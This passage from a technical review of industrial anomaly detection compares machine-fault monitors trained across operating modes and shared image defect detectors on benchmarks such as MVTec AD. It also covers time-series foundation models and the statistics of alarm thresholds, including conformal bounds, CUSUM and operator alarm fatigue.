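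The researchers suggest that data from the first turbine sometimes filled gaps in the second one's records, such as a missing season. But most of this comparison measured how well the models recognised states such as downtime and service, and only three case studies covered faults. In one of them, a cooling system problem caused a sensor reading to drift. The adjusted models detected the problem later than the model trained on a full year of the turbine's own data, but weeks before the repair. One adjusted model, which had two months of adjustment data, reacted a week later still, so more adjustment data did not make it more sensitive.

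Farber and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory studied the same kind of gap within a single system. They wanted to keep nuclear-plant monitors useful during power changes, when operators currently switch them off. They tested the idea on a simulated chain of four masses connected by springs and dampers. In the first mode, one mass was held still, and in the second, all four could move. The researchers trained the monitors on a simulated year of data from the first mode and between 0.1% and 100% of a year from the second, then tested them on eight more years of the second mode.

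Most of the methods predicted each reading from all the others. The simplest versions trained on the sparse mode alone or on both modes pooled together. Two other versions tried to transfer what the model had learned:

- Weighting gave rare conditions more influence in training, with each record's weight inversely proportional to how common similar records were. In one example, the sparse mode made up 1% of the data but received 5.4% of the weight.
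- The two-part method first trained a model M₁ on the well-covered mode. It then trained a second model M₂ on what M₁ failed to explain in the sparse mode, and added the two predictions:

x̂ = M₁(x) + M₂(x − M₁(x))

The researchers also tested autoencoders, keeping the encoder from the first mode and retraining only the decoder. They tested several versions of PCA as well, including one that combined the main directions of variation from both modes and treated any variation outside them as suspect.

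They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as the threshold is lowered to catch more faults. A perfect monitor would score 1, and random guessing scored about 0.2 here. No method could come close to 1, because each simulated fault grew gradually from zero and was undetectable at first.

| Simulated system | Method | Score with 0.1% of the sparse data | Effect of more sparse data |
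|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear prediction, sparse mode only | About 0.2 | Jumps to just over 0.8 after 1 to 2% |
| Linear | Linear prediction, modes pooled | 0.4 to 0.55 | Reaches 0.8 at about 1% |
| Linear | Linear prediction with weighting or two parts | About 0.8 | Little change |
| Linear | PCA, modes pooled or combined | Over 0.8 | Little change |
| Nonlinear | Neural networks, all versions | About 0.2 | Stays near chance until about 10%, then most rise towards 0.8 |
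| Nonlinear | Linear prediction using both modes | 0.4 to 0.5 | Slight improvement |
| Nonlinear | PCA using both modes | 0.45 to 0.56 | Little change |

On the linear system, about nine hours of data from the sparse mode (0.1% of a year) was enough for both transfer methods. Plain PCA on the pooled data did equally well, so the transfer methods helped only with the prediction models. Data from the well-covered mode clearly helped, since a linear prediction model trained on nine hours of the sparse mode alone did no better than chance.

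The nonlinear system had springs whose force did not grow in proportion to their stretch. Neural networks can describe such springs, but they needed about five weeks of data (10% of a year) before they did better than chance. Linear methods did better with less data, probably because some roughly linear relationships held in both modes. But once plenty of sparse-mode data were available, linear models trained only on that mode did better than those trained on both. A single linear model probably could not fit both modes well, so including the old data worsened its performance.

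Simulation made this comparison possible because the researchers knew exactly when each fault began, could repeat every test on five datasets, and could change the amount of data or the nonlinearity while holding the rest constant. They could not have done this with a real plant that had only two fan failures. The results therefore support a general warning that a more flexible model can need far more data from a new operating mode, even when it describes the system better.

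These results do not establish how many hours of data a plant needs. Releasing one mass creates a single new mode, whereas a reactor that reduces power passes through many levels while valves and pumps change. Nine hours from one real power reduction may also contain less variety than nine hours of simulated motion. The results also do not show how linear a real plant is. Farber and colleagues propose a measure of nonlinearity based on how much of each reading a linear model fails to predict from the others. Their nonlinear systems scored only 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer could calculate this score for a plant, but random noise also raises it, and full-power records cannot reveal nonlinear behaviour that appears only at lower power.

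### Modes too rare to learn

Rare operating modes can remain a problem even after years of recording. In the turbine study, Felgueira found that models that did not use past temperatures as inputs predicted too low a bearing temperature when the blades turned to stop the rotor. The training data contained few such stops. A healthy bearing was therefore hotter than predicted, as a faulty one would be.

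A separate model for the rare mode needs enough readings to set a reliable limit. Suppose the bearing's residuals in that mode follow a normal distribution, and the engineer estimates their average and standard deviation from n independent readings. To keep the average false alarm rate at 0.27%, the limit must allow for errors in both estimates. If the estimated standard deviation is 1.2 °C, the limit is 5.1 °C with ten readings, which is still low enough to catch the 6 °C fault. The limit rises to 8.7 °C with five readings and 27 °C with three.

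This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. Thirty temperatures from one emergency stop reveal little about how stops differ, so they may be hardly more useful than a single reading. The engineer can group the mode with a similar one, as Natsumeda and colleagues did, or collect more healthy examples by deliberately running the machine in that mode.

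## One narrow model for each machine, or one broad model for many

Natsumeda and colleagues got better results when similar operating modes shared a model than when each mode had its own or all modes shared one. Researchers who inspect factory products with cameras have gone much further, using a single model for dozens of products, mostly because a factory with hundreds of products would otherwise have to train and maintain hundreds of models. According to *A Survey of Recent Advances in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, by Jiang, Hu and Zheng, the field had settled by 2023 on a separate detector for each product, trained only on defect-free images, and researchers using large pretrained models have since departed from that practice. If a shared model detects defects just as well, narrow training matters less than the bearing example suggests.

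### Fifteen products in one model

MVTec AD, the most widely used test of this kind, contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, including bottles, screws and leather. It has 3,629 healthy images for training and 1,725 healthy and defective images for testing. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors trained separately on each product with the same detectors trained once on all 15. The shared models received no product labels.

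The results below are AUROC, the probability that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random healthy one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Method | How it finds defects | One model per product | One model for all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | Learns to recognise patches pasted into healthy images | 96.1% | 77.5% |
| PaDiM | Measures the distance from a statistical description of healthy features | 95.5% | 84.2% |
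| DRAEM | Learns to repair artificial defects | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| UniAD, from the same paper | Reconstructs features, with obstacles to copying | 96.6% | 96.5% |

With DRAEM, the share of image pairs in the wrong order rose from one in 50 to about one in eight. DRAEM's score on cables fell from 91.8% to 57.8%, only slightly better than guessing.

The comparison is not quite even, because most of the older methods' separate scores come from their original papers, while You and colleagues ran the shared versions themselves. They used the published code, whose settings may have suited single products better. The later benchmark *A Comprehensive Library* (2025) reports only 54.5% for a shared DRAEM, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how the model is trained. Still, these differences seem unlikely to account fully for losses of 10 to 19 points in three quite different methods.

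You et al. traced the problem in reconstruction methods to networks that copy their input, defects included. A simple network trained on all 15 products reached a lower reconstruction error than the same network trained on one, but it was much worse at detecting defects. Copying is easier to learn than what 15 different healthy products look like, so varied training data push the network towards copying.

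UniAD reconstructs features with a transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from all parts of an image. To make copying difficult, it stops each patch from drawing on itself or its close neighbours, adds noise to the features, and gives every decoder layer a set of values learned from healthy images. Without these changes, the shared transformer scored 69.5%.

### How far the gap has closed

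Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Dinomaly*, weakened the network further by switching off random units during training, using attention that spreads over the whole image instead of focusing on one patch, and requiring the output to match only the sum of several layers' features.

Their follow-up, *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), adds a correction for context. A car is normal on a motorway but abnormal on a footpath, and a shared model may learn to reconstruct both cars and pedestrians anywhere. Dinomaly2 therefore subtracts a summary of the whole image from the features of each patch before reconstructing them. This resembles subtracting the temperature expected at the current load from a bearing's measured temperature. It could share a weakness of the models that used oil temperature as an input, because a defect large enough to change the whole image would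 also change the summary.

| Benchmark | Method | One model per product | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, 15 products | Dinomaly | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| MVTec AD, 15 products | Dinomaly2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| VisA, 12 products | Dinomaly | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| VisA, 12 products | Dinomaly2 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Real-IAD, 30 products from five angles | Dinomaly | 92.0% | 89.3% |

These are the fairest comparisons available, because each row uses the same method and images and changes little besides whether the model is shared. On MVTec AD and VisA, sharing now barely lowers scores, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. On Real-IAD, the shared Dinomaly puts a third more pairs in the wrong order than the separate models do.

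The largest shared Dinomaly2 reaches 92.1% on Real-IAD, slightly more than the separate Dinomaly models. But it is a bigger network, and at the original size the shared Dinomaly2 scores just over 91%. A fair test would need separate Dinomaly2 models on the same images, but the comparison of shared and separate models covers only MVTec AD and VisA. So the gap on varied products has narrowed a lot, but it is unclear whether it has closed.

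Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MambaADv2* that their shared model beat earlier methods on six datasets, including all three in the table. They still say the main weakness of reconstruction methods is a tendency to reconstruct defects.

Sharing one model across products can even help. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes separate models that flagged harmless noise in the background of capsule photographs, which hid the real defects. The shared model did this less often, probably because it was trained on many more backgrounds. Data from more products are useful when they show more of the harmless variation that all the products have in common.

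### Broad features and a narrow reference set

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues published in 2022, shows most clearly how broad and narrow data can work together. It needs no training on the factory's images beyond storing some of them in processed form:

1. A network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs converts each image into a grid of feature vectors. Each vector describes one small patch and its surroundings.
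2. The engineer runs healthy images of the product through the network and stores the vectors. To save memory, the software keeps a subset chosen so that every discarded vector has a close stand-in.
3. For a new image, the software computes the vectors in the same way and finds the nearest stored vector to each.
4. The distance to that neighbour is the patch's score, and the largest patch score becomes the score of the image.

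Leaving out a small correction in the published method, the score of an image x is

s(x) = maxₚ minₘ ‖fₚ(x) − m‖

where fₚ(x) is the feature vector of patch p and m runs over the stored healthy vectors.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the stored patches of a healthy metal plate lie at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). A healthy patch of a new plate lies at (0.95, 0.1), which is 0.05 from its nearest stored patch. A scratch at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.76 from its nearest stored patch, so a threshold of 0.2 catches it. The engineer then adds healthy patches of a wooden product to the same store, and one of them lies at (0.6, 0.7). The scratch is now only 0.1 from a stored patch, so the monitor misses it.

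The network is the same before and after, and it learned from millions of images unrelated to plates. The stored reference set determines whether the scratch counts as normal. The narrowness is now in this set rather than in the features, so an engineer can see it and change it. As with the bearing's temperature range, enlarging the accepted region never moves a fault further away from it.

Collisions like the one between wood and scratched metal seem to be rare on MVTec AD. Guo and colleagues report that PatchCore scores 99.1% there with a separate store for each product, and *A Comprehensive Library* reports 98.8% with a shared store. Real feature vectors have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room between products. PatchCore also keeps the stored vectors as separate points, so unlike the linear models of Yamaç and colleagues, it does not fill in the space between two groups. However,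 it accepts healthy patches in any arrangement because its nearest-neighbour search ignores position. Hu and colleagues note that the same feature can be normal in one position and a defect in another, and PatchCore cannot distinguish these cases.

Dinomaly divides the work in a similar way, with a broadly pretrained encoder that stays fixed and a decoder that learns only from healthy factory images. Much of its accuracy comes from the encoder. With the same shortened training, Dinomaly2 scored 98.7% on MVTec AD without any of the five changes that Guo and colleagues made, and 99.7% with all five. Guo and colleagues also found that encoders whose features were better at classifying ordinary photographs tended to be better at detecting defects. The neuron-range method of Hinkamp and colleagues uses the same division.

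Broad features can also reduce the number of images of healthy products a factory needs. With four images per product, a single Dinomaly2 model shared across products scored 98.1% on MVTec AD, after the researchers flipped, rotated and shifted the images to add variety. PatchCore scored only 74.9% with four, probably because such a small reference set leaves out much of the normal variation, as a narrow training range can.

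### Mixed products and products added later

The scores so far are averages of separate results for each product, so each product can have its own threshold. Suppose healthy wood, with its irregular grain, has an anomaly score of about 3, defective wood 5, healthy bottles 1 and defective bottles 2. Separate thresholds work perfectly, but any single threshold that catches the defective bottles also rejects all the healthy wood.

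*Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) found that earlier shared models did noticeably worse when tested on all products together. When Guo and colleagues ranked all the MVTec AD images in one list, PatchCore scored 89.0% and Dinomaly2 98.9%. A factory that knows which product is on the line can avoid much of this loss by setting a separate threshold for each product. Similarly, recording a machine's operating mode allows a separate threshold for each mode.

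A shared model can also lose accuracy on earlier machines when it is trained on new ones. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests models that learn the MVTec AD products one after another. After the last product, a method called CFA had an average AUROC of 62.3%. It still scored 98.4% on zippers but only 30.9% on bottles, so it usually gave healthy bottles higher anomaly scores than defective ones. An owner who adds machines to a shared model one at a time runs the same risk, and has to keep the old healthy records for retraining. With separate models, adding a machine doesn't change the models that monitor the old ones. With a PatchCore-style store, the engineer adds vectors for the new machine without changing the features.

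### Harder inspection tasks

Near-perfect scores on MVTec AD are weak evidence that a detector will work in difficult factories. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) shows two leading detectors that excel on MVTec AD but fail on images from two real-world datasets.

MVTec, the company behind MVTec AD, has since published a harder dataset. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents eight inspection tasks with more than 8,000 images, including transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and products whose healthy examples vary a lot. In March 2025, the leading methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how well they outline the defective areas and is not directly comparable with the image scores above. According to MVTec, the test images include lighting that the training images may not contain, much as a machine may run at a load missing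 from its training data.

*Kaputt* (2025) tests another weakness, handling very varied items with few healthy images of each. Anomaly detectors and large vision-language models reached at most 56.96% AUROC. Some items have a printed hole in their design, and others crease naturally without being damaged. General knowledge of what damage looks like can't settle such cases, because the answer depends on what that particular item looks like when intact.

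Both datasets show that broadly pretrained models still needed examples of healthy operation covering the conditions of use. Neither provides a comparison between one model shared across machines and a separate model for each.

### Sensor data without local training

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many kinds of time series, so they can forecast a new one without further training. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes how to use several of them as monitors. TimesFM, from Google, was trained on about 100 billion real and synthetic data points. Its anomaly score is the difference between its forecast and the next readings. Chronos works similarly, but first converts the readings into a fixed vocabulary, as a language model does with text. MOMENT was trained to fill in hidden stretches of a series, so its reconstruction error can be the score. If these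 models worked well as monitors, a plant could monitor a new machine almost from its first day.

*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested TimesFM on data from a real water-treatment plant with 51 sensor and control channels. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days with anomalies. TimesFM forecast each channel separately from its last 100 readings, and the researchers added up the errors.

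TimesFM's forecast error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended. In between, the error fell almost to zero, because the 100 readings TimesFM used were by then all anomalous and it forecast more of the same. This explains why the method misses lasting faults. Uray and colleagues report an F1 score close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold they tuned on the test data, since even random flagging scores 0.218.

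Suppose the bearing temperature jumps from 70 to 76 °C at constant load and stays there, with one reading an hour. The first residual is about 6 °C. After 100 hours, or about four days, the forecasting model's input contains only readings of 76 °C, so it forecasts 76 °C and the residual is zero. A local model that predicts 70 °C at that load would still give a residual of 6 °C. If the temperature instead rises by 0.1 °C a day, the forecasting model's residual may never become large.

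Uray and colleagues also tried a design closer to PatchCore. They used TimesFM only to produce features, then trained an isolation forest on those from the plant's normal days. An isolation forest flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The table compares this design's results with those from an earlier study on the same data.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random flagging | 0.218 |
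| TimesFM features with an isolation forest | 0.480 |
| Distance from the average healthy reading | 0.782 |
| Distance to the nearest healthy reading | 0.782 |
| Best of the small neural networks | 0.829 |
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.833 |

Every method below the first row used the plant's own normal data, and the simplest ones did far better than the pretrained model's features. PCA uses the same description of normal for the whole week, so a lasting anomaly still counts as abnormal.

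These scores are strong evidence against one way of using one model, and weaker evidence against pretraining in general. Uray and colleagues tested a single foundation model on one plant, without fine-tuning it. They treated the channels separately, so the forecasts could not show that two sensors had stopped moving together. They also paired the model's features only with an isolation forest, not with the nearest-neighbour search that works well for images.

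Other tests have favoured pretrained models. Uray and colleagues point to ChronosAD, which uses features from Chronos and reports strong results on a wide range of benchmarks. They cannot yet tell whether the model, the data or the detector explains the difference. *RATFM* (2025) found that foundation models with no local training outperformed other existing methods on its data. Giving them a similar stretch of data as an example improved the results again, while fine-tuning on data from other domains brought no substantial gain. The example serves partly the same purpose as PatchCore's stored patches, because it gives a general model something specific to compare with.

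Some recent studies also include baselines that need no training. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) compares its adapted foundation models with methods such as repeating the last value or averaging the values on either side. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the variance within a moving window as a baseline. Any of these can score well on a benchmark full of sudden jumps, so a foundation model has to beat them before its results can be credited to pretraining.

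### A plant with one machine of its kind

The case for a shared model is strongest in a factory with many products and plenty of healthy images of each. A similar case applies to an owner of a hundred similar turbines, and Roelofs and colleagues showed that one turbine's data can help another. A plant with a single unusual compressor has no similar machines to pool data from, and a shared model would not reduce the number of models it needs.

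A broad model also has to work out which kind of normal applies to each reading. In the image benchmarks it can usually do this from the photograph, which shows whether the product is a bottle or a cable. A bearing's temperature does not show the load, and pretraining on billions of readings from elsewhere does not provide the load or the temperature at which this bearing should run.

A forecasting model that adapts to the last 100 readings is better suited to reporting that something has just changed, and Uray and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. Because it adapts, it soon stops raising alarms after the compressor moves to a new load, but it also stops responding to a lasting fault.

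For the fault monitor, the plant could try pretrained features with a stored set of its own healthy records, grouped by load. It should also run PCA and a nearest-neighbour search on the same records for comparison, since both need little computation and did well on the water plant with a week of normal data. The test should include simulated faults that last longer than the model's input window and some that develop slowly, because a model that starts treating a fault as normal within days would still pass a test with only short, sudden faults.

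## Choosing the alarm threshold: false alarms against missed faults

Whichever model the plant chooses for its compressor, the engineer still has to set the anomaly score that triggers an alarm. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed faults, and the engineer can estimate only the false alarm rate from healthy records.

### One threshold, two error rates

For the bearing monitor that predicts temperature from load and weather, residuals during healthy operation have a standard deviation of 1.2 °C. The table compares three alarm limits, assuming these residuals are normally distributed and the monitor takes one reading an hour. It covers a mild fault that adds 3 °C and a severe one that adds 6 °C.

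| Limit on the residual | Healthy readings outside the limit | False alarms | Faulty readings missed, 3 °C fault | Faulty readings missed, 6 °C fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 °C | 4.6% | About 400 a year | 31% | 0.1% |
| 3.6 °C | 0.27% | About 24 a year | 69% | 2% |
| 4.8 °C | 0.006% | About one every two years | 93% | 16% |

The engineer can fill in the first three columns from healthy data. The last two also require the size of the fault, which the engineer doesn't know if the plant has no recorded faults. At a limit of 3.6 °C, the monitor could miss 2% or 69% of faulty readings depending on the size of the fault, and the healthy records would look the same in both cases.

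In principle the best threshold is the one that minimises the yearly cost of both errors,

cost = c₁Nα + c₂λβ

where N is the number of scores a year, α the chance that a healthy score crosses the threshold, λ the number of faults a year and β the share of them that the monitor misses. The costs of a false alarm and a missed fault are c₁ and c₂. An engineer can estimate everything here except β, and λ only roughly. In practice, many engineers therefore decide how many false alarms the staff can handle, set the threshold to match, and accept whatever β results. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, describe the same difficulty with falsified sensor signals in nuclear reactors. Real examples are so rare that nobody can properly test how often a detector misses them.

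### A limit on false alarms for any model

The false-alarm figures in the table depend on the normal distribution, and real scores often include more extreme values than it predicts. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain a method that doesn't need to assume any distribution. The engineer trains the model on part of the healthy data, then computes its scores on n healthy readings held back from training. For a new reading, the software calculates

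p = (1 + number of held-back scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen rate α. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than all the held-back ones. Using the largest held-back score as the threshold therefore gives

P(false alarm) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

for each new healthy reading. The proof is short. If the new reading is healthy and comparable with the old ones, its score is simply one of n + 1 scores, and each of them is equally likely to be the largest. With 999 held-back scores, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%.

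If a monitor computes scores at a steady rate, the bound is one false alarm in a period as long as the held-back record. To limit false alarms to one a year, a plant has to hold back a year of scores from healthy operation.

The bound holds only on average over all the sets of readings the engineer might have held back. Any one set may happen to contain no high scores, which makes the threshold too low. With 999 independent scores, about one threshold in twenty has a true false-alarm rate above 0.3%, three times the stated limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the results for new readings depend on one another because they all use the same held-back set, so an unlucky set affects every later reading. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives a stricter upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds with high probability for the particular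 set in use, but applying it catches fewer faults.

The bound on false alarms does not limit missed faults. A monitor that gave each reading a random score, regardless of the sensor data, would satisfy the bound but flag faulty readings no more often than healthy ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the proof does not depend on how well the score separates faulty readings from healthy ones.

### Four simulated hours at full power

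Villarreal and colleagues on the NRC staff set the threshold for their pump monitor using data from only four simulated hours at full power, or 14,878 readings of each of the seven signals. The autoencoder's errors on these data averaged 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.061.

The staff first set the threshold at the largest of these errors, which made it too sensitive. One likely reason is that the errors came from the training data. The network had 251,783 adjustable parameters and only 104,146 readings to learn from, so it could have fitted some of the random variation in those readings. Its errors on new healthy windows would then be larger. The conformal bound does not cover a threshold chosen from training errors.

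Held-back scores would not have solved the problem either. With about 14,900 of them, the bound allows one false alarm in 14,900 scores. A single monitor producing one score a second, or 86,400 a day, could therefore raise about six false alarms a day.

Doubling the threshold, as the staff did, certainly reduced false alarms, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the training record because none of its scores came near the new threshold. If the training errors were roughly normally distributed, the largest would have been about 0.86 and the doubled threshold about 1.7. A fault would then have to raise the error to almost three times its average to trigger an alarm.

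The first network detected the simulated malfunctions in all 27 test runs. Each run lasted an hour, and together they covered runaway pumps and failures of the upper and lower seals, with severities from 0.1% to 50%. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, ranging from 2.1 seconds at the 5th percentile to 42.5 seconds at the 95th. A second network, trained on labelled malfunctions, then identified the correct malfunction in every run. This network always picks one of the six malfunctions it knows, even for a healthy pump, so it depends on the first network to filter out normal operation.

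The tests contain much less evidence about false alarms. The healthy minutes before the malfunctions add up to about 8.5 hours, so even if no false alarms occurred in that time, the true rate could still be several a day. Every run also started from the same full-power state of the simulator. The staff started each malfunction suddenly, whereas wear usually develops slowly.

A lower threshold would not have helped with the leaking heat-exchanger tube, because the monitor could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. For malfunctions that affect the signals, Villarreal and colleagues suggest comparing scores from normal operation with scores from realistic malfunctions and setting the threshold between them. This gives an estimate of β, but only for malfunctions that someone thought to simulate.

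### When new readings are not comparable with old ones

The proof of the conformal bound assumes that the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is rarely true of sensor readings from a running machine. A bearing that is slightly warm now will probably still be warm in a minute, so some orderings are more likely than others. Four hours of records may also be too little to show how readings differ between day and night.

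Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use an earlier theorem to show how far the bound can loosen. With the largest old score as the threshold, it becomes

P(false alarm) ≤ (1 + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Each dᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the probabilities would change if the new score swapped places with old score i. If the scores are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the bound reduces to the original one. If the reactor drops to 70% power and all its scores rise, every dᵢ can approach 1. The bound then approaches 100% and no longer gives a useful limit on false alarms.

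A partial remedy is to give more weight to old scores that are more comparable with the new one. Some methods favour recent scores, while Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from past predictions, so their method can capture repeating cycles. But weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If the weights add up to W, with each weight at most 1, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(W + 1). For a plant with 14,900 scores whose weights add up to only 99, that rate is 1%.

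Weighting cannot make up for missing records, such as scores at 70% power from a plant that has only run at 99%. It can also make a fault harder to detect. If the fault develops unnoticed, its scores join the past scores that set the threshold, and the threshold rises with the fault. Lasting changes in a healthy machine may also require resetting the threshold from one year to the next.

### A small error rate and a great many scores

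Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. A monitor that computes one score a minute computes 525,600 a year, so a rate of 0.1% produces about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. Across 200 such machines, that is 288 a day. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* that in industrial control systems, where scores can come every ten seconds, a rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every three hours.

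The 200 machines produce about 105,000 false alarms a year, but only 100 faults if each machine develops one every two years. Even if the monitor catches every fault, with one alarm for each, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, each machine could have only one false alarm every two years, or about one in a million scores. To guarantee that rate using the conformal bound, the owner would have to hold back two years of healthy scores per machine.

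Some statistical methods limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, which is closer to what the staff experience. The best known is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of m readings from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m

and flags the k readings with the lowest p-values. Here α is the largest acceptable share of false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried it on a public dataset called Shuttle with α at 20%. About 18% of the flagged readings were false alarms, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

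It helps less when faults are rare. Suppose the owner applies it every minute to the scores of all 200 machines, with α at 10%. In nearly every minute all the machines are healthy, so any alarm is false. The guarantee then only limits false alarms to a tenth of those minutes, which still allows about 144 minutes with false alarms every day.

Testing less often reduces the number of false alarms. With one score per machine per day, the same guarantee allows a false alarm on at most one healthy day in ten. But a single faulty machine among 200 is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0005 or lower, which requires at least 1,999 held-back scores. At one score a day, that is more than five years of healthy records, unless the owner can pool scores from similar machines.

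### Scores that rise together

Correlation between successive scores groups the healthy scores that exceed the threshold without changing their average number. If each group lasts ten minutes, the 526 false alarms a year from one machine form about 53 episodes. Software that reports each episode once would therefore reduce the number of false alarms by a factor of about ten without missing any more faults.

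A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two high scores in a row. If 0.1% of healthy scores are high and the scores are independent, this cuts the false alarm rate to one in a million. If half of all healthy high scores are followed by another, the rate falls only to 0.05%. At one score a minute, that is about five false alarms a week, while an engineer who assumed independence would expect one every two years.

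False alarms can also be correlated across machines. If 200 bearings are exposed to the same weather and the model predicts slightly too low a temperature on hot days, there could be almost no false alarms on most days and thousands during a heatwave, even though the average is 288 a day.

### Adding up evidence over time

A small fault may never push a single reading past the limit, but it will keep the readings on the same side of the expected value hour after hour. A monitor that combines readings over time can detect the fault without lowering the limit for single readings, although it takes longer because the evidence has to accumulate.

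The simplest way to reduce both false alarms and missed faults is to average the prediction error over time. Dahm and colleagues built a monitor that predicts the neutron count in a research reactor at Purdue University five seconds ahead. They tested it with false signals that imitated a shutdown while the reactor was still running. When they applied a threshold to the error of each single second, they classified at most 77% of the seconds in these tests correctly, even when the threshold was low enough to flag 12% of normal seconds. They then raised an alarm if the average error over either the last 5 or the last 60 seconds crossed its own threshold, which classified 93% correctly and flagged 0.8% of normal seconds.

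Dahm and colleagues write that averaging improved accuracy on all their datasets, but their figures include a single-second threshold that flagged only 0.2% of normal seconds. The clear improvement was in detection. The 60-second average picks up subtler changes than the 5-second one but reacts later, because at first most of its seconds come from before the change. The tests used falsified signals, so they give only indirect evidence about worn equipment.

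The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does not need a fixed window. For faults that heat the bearing, it updates a running total S after each residual r:

S ← max(0, S + r/σ − k)

σ is the standard deviation of healthy residuals, and k is an allowance in standard deviations, usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a limit h. Healthy residuals average zero, so subtracting the allowance tends to bring the total back down. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a run of residuals 1.5 standard deviations too high adds 1 to the total at each reading and triggers an alarm at the sixth. The same run would never trigger an alarm under a limit of three standard deviations on single readings.

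The next table compares this CUSUM with a limit on single readings for the bearing. Both give about one false alarm per 930 readings. The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed residuals.

| Fault | Average readings until an alarm, single-reading limit | Average readings until an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1.2 °C | 52 | 10 |
| Adds 3 °C | 3.5 | 3 |
| Adds 6 °C | 1 | 1.7 |

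CUSUM detects the smallest fault five times as fast as a limit on single readings does, but the largest fault slightly more slowly. An engineer can use both methods, with a high limit on single readings to catch sudden faults, but the false alarms from both then add up.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, also sets a target for missed faults. It compares two hypotheses, that the residuals average zero or that they average δ, and adds up the evidence for the second:

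L ← L + (δ/σ²)(r − δ/2)

The test signals a fault when L rises above ln((1 − β)/α) and classes the machine as healthy when L falls below ln(β/(1 − α)). L then restarts from zero. Suppose δ is 1.2 °C, α is 0.1% and β is 1%. The limits are then 6.9 and −4.6, and the test takes an average of about 14 readings to confirm a fault and about nine to confirm a healthy bearing. With hourly readings, a healthy bearing goes through about 950 tests a year, which produce about one false alarm.

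β is still unknown, because the 1% applies only to a fault that adds exactly δ. If the real fault adds less, the test misses it more often, so the engineer still has to guess how much the fault will add.

Both methods also accumulate the model's errors. If the model predicts 1 °C too low in conditions it has rarely seen, a healthy bearing will trigger the CUSUM after about 14 readings on average, although 1 °C is well within the limit for a single reading. Correlation between residuals has a similar effect. If each hourly residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the average of 60 residuals is only about as precise as the average of four independent ones. An engineer who ignores this correlation will set h too low and get far more false alarms than the table implies.

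### How operators respond to frequent alarms

Much of the evidence on how people respond to too many alarms comes from accident investigations. At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident, according to a briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas human-factors group. The note concludes that operators "had little choice" at such rates. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, the British safety regulator.

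A few badly set alarms can produce most of a plant's alarm activity. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. After a review, the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average alarm rate fell by 26%.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) warns that when alarms are too frequent in normal running, operators stop believing them and habitually ignore them. If fewer than one alarm in a thousand is genuine, operators are nearly always right to disbelieve an alarm, but the habit leads them to ignore the genuine ones too. Staff may also switch the monitor off, and it then misses every later fault.

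These accidents are good evidence that operators cannot work through hundreds or thousands of alarms, but they do not show what share of false alarms a maintenance engineer who gets a few alarms a week would tolerate. Many of the alarms came from real disturbances, so they were not false alarms on healthy machines, and many other things also went wrong in the accidents.

### Limits in the alarm standards

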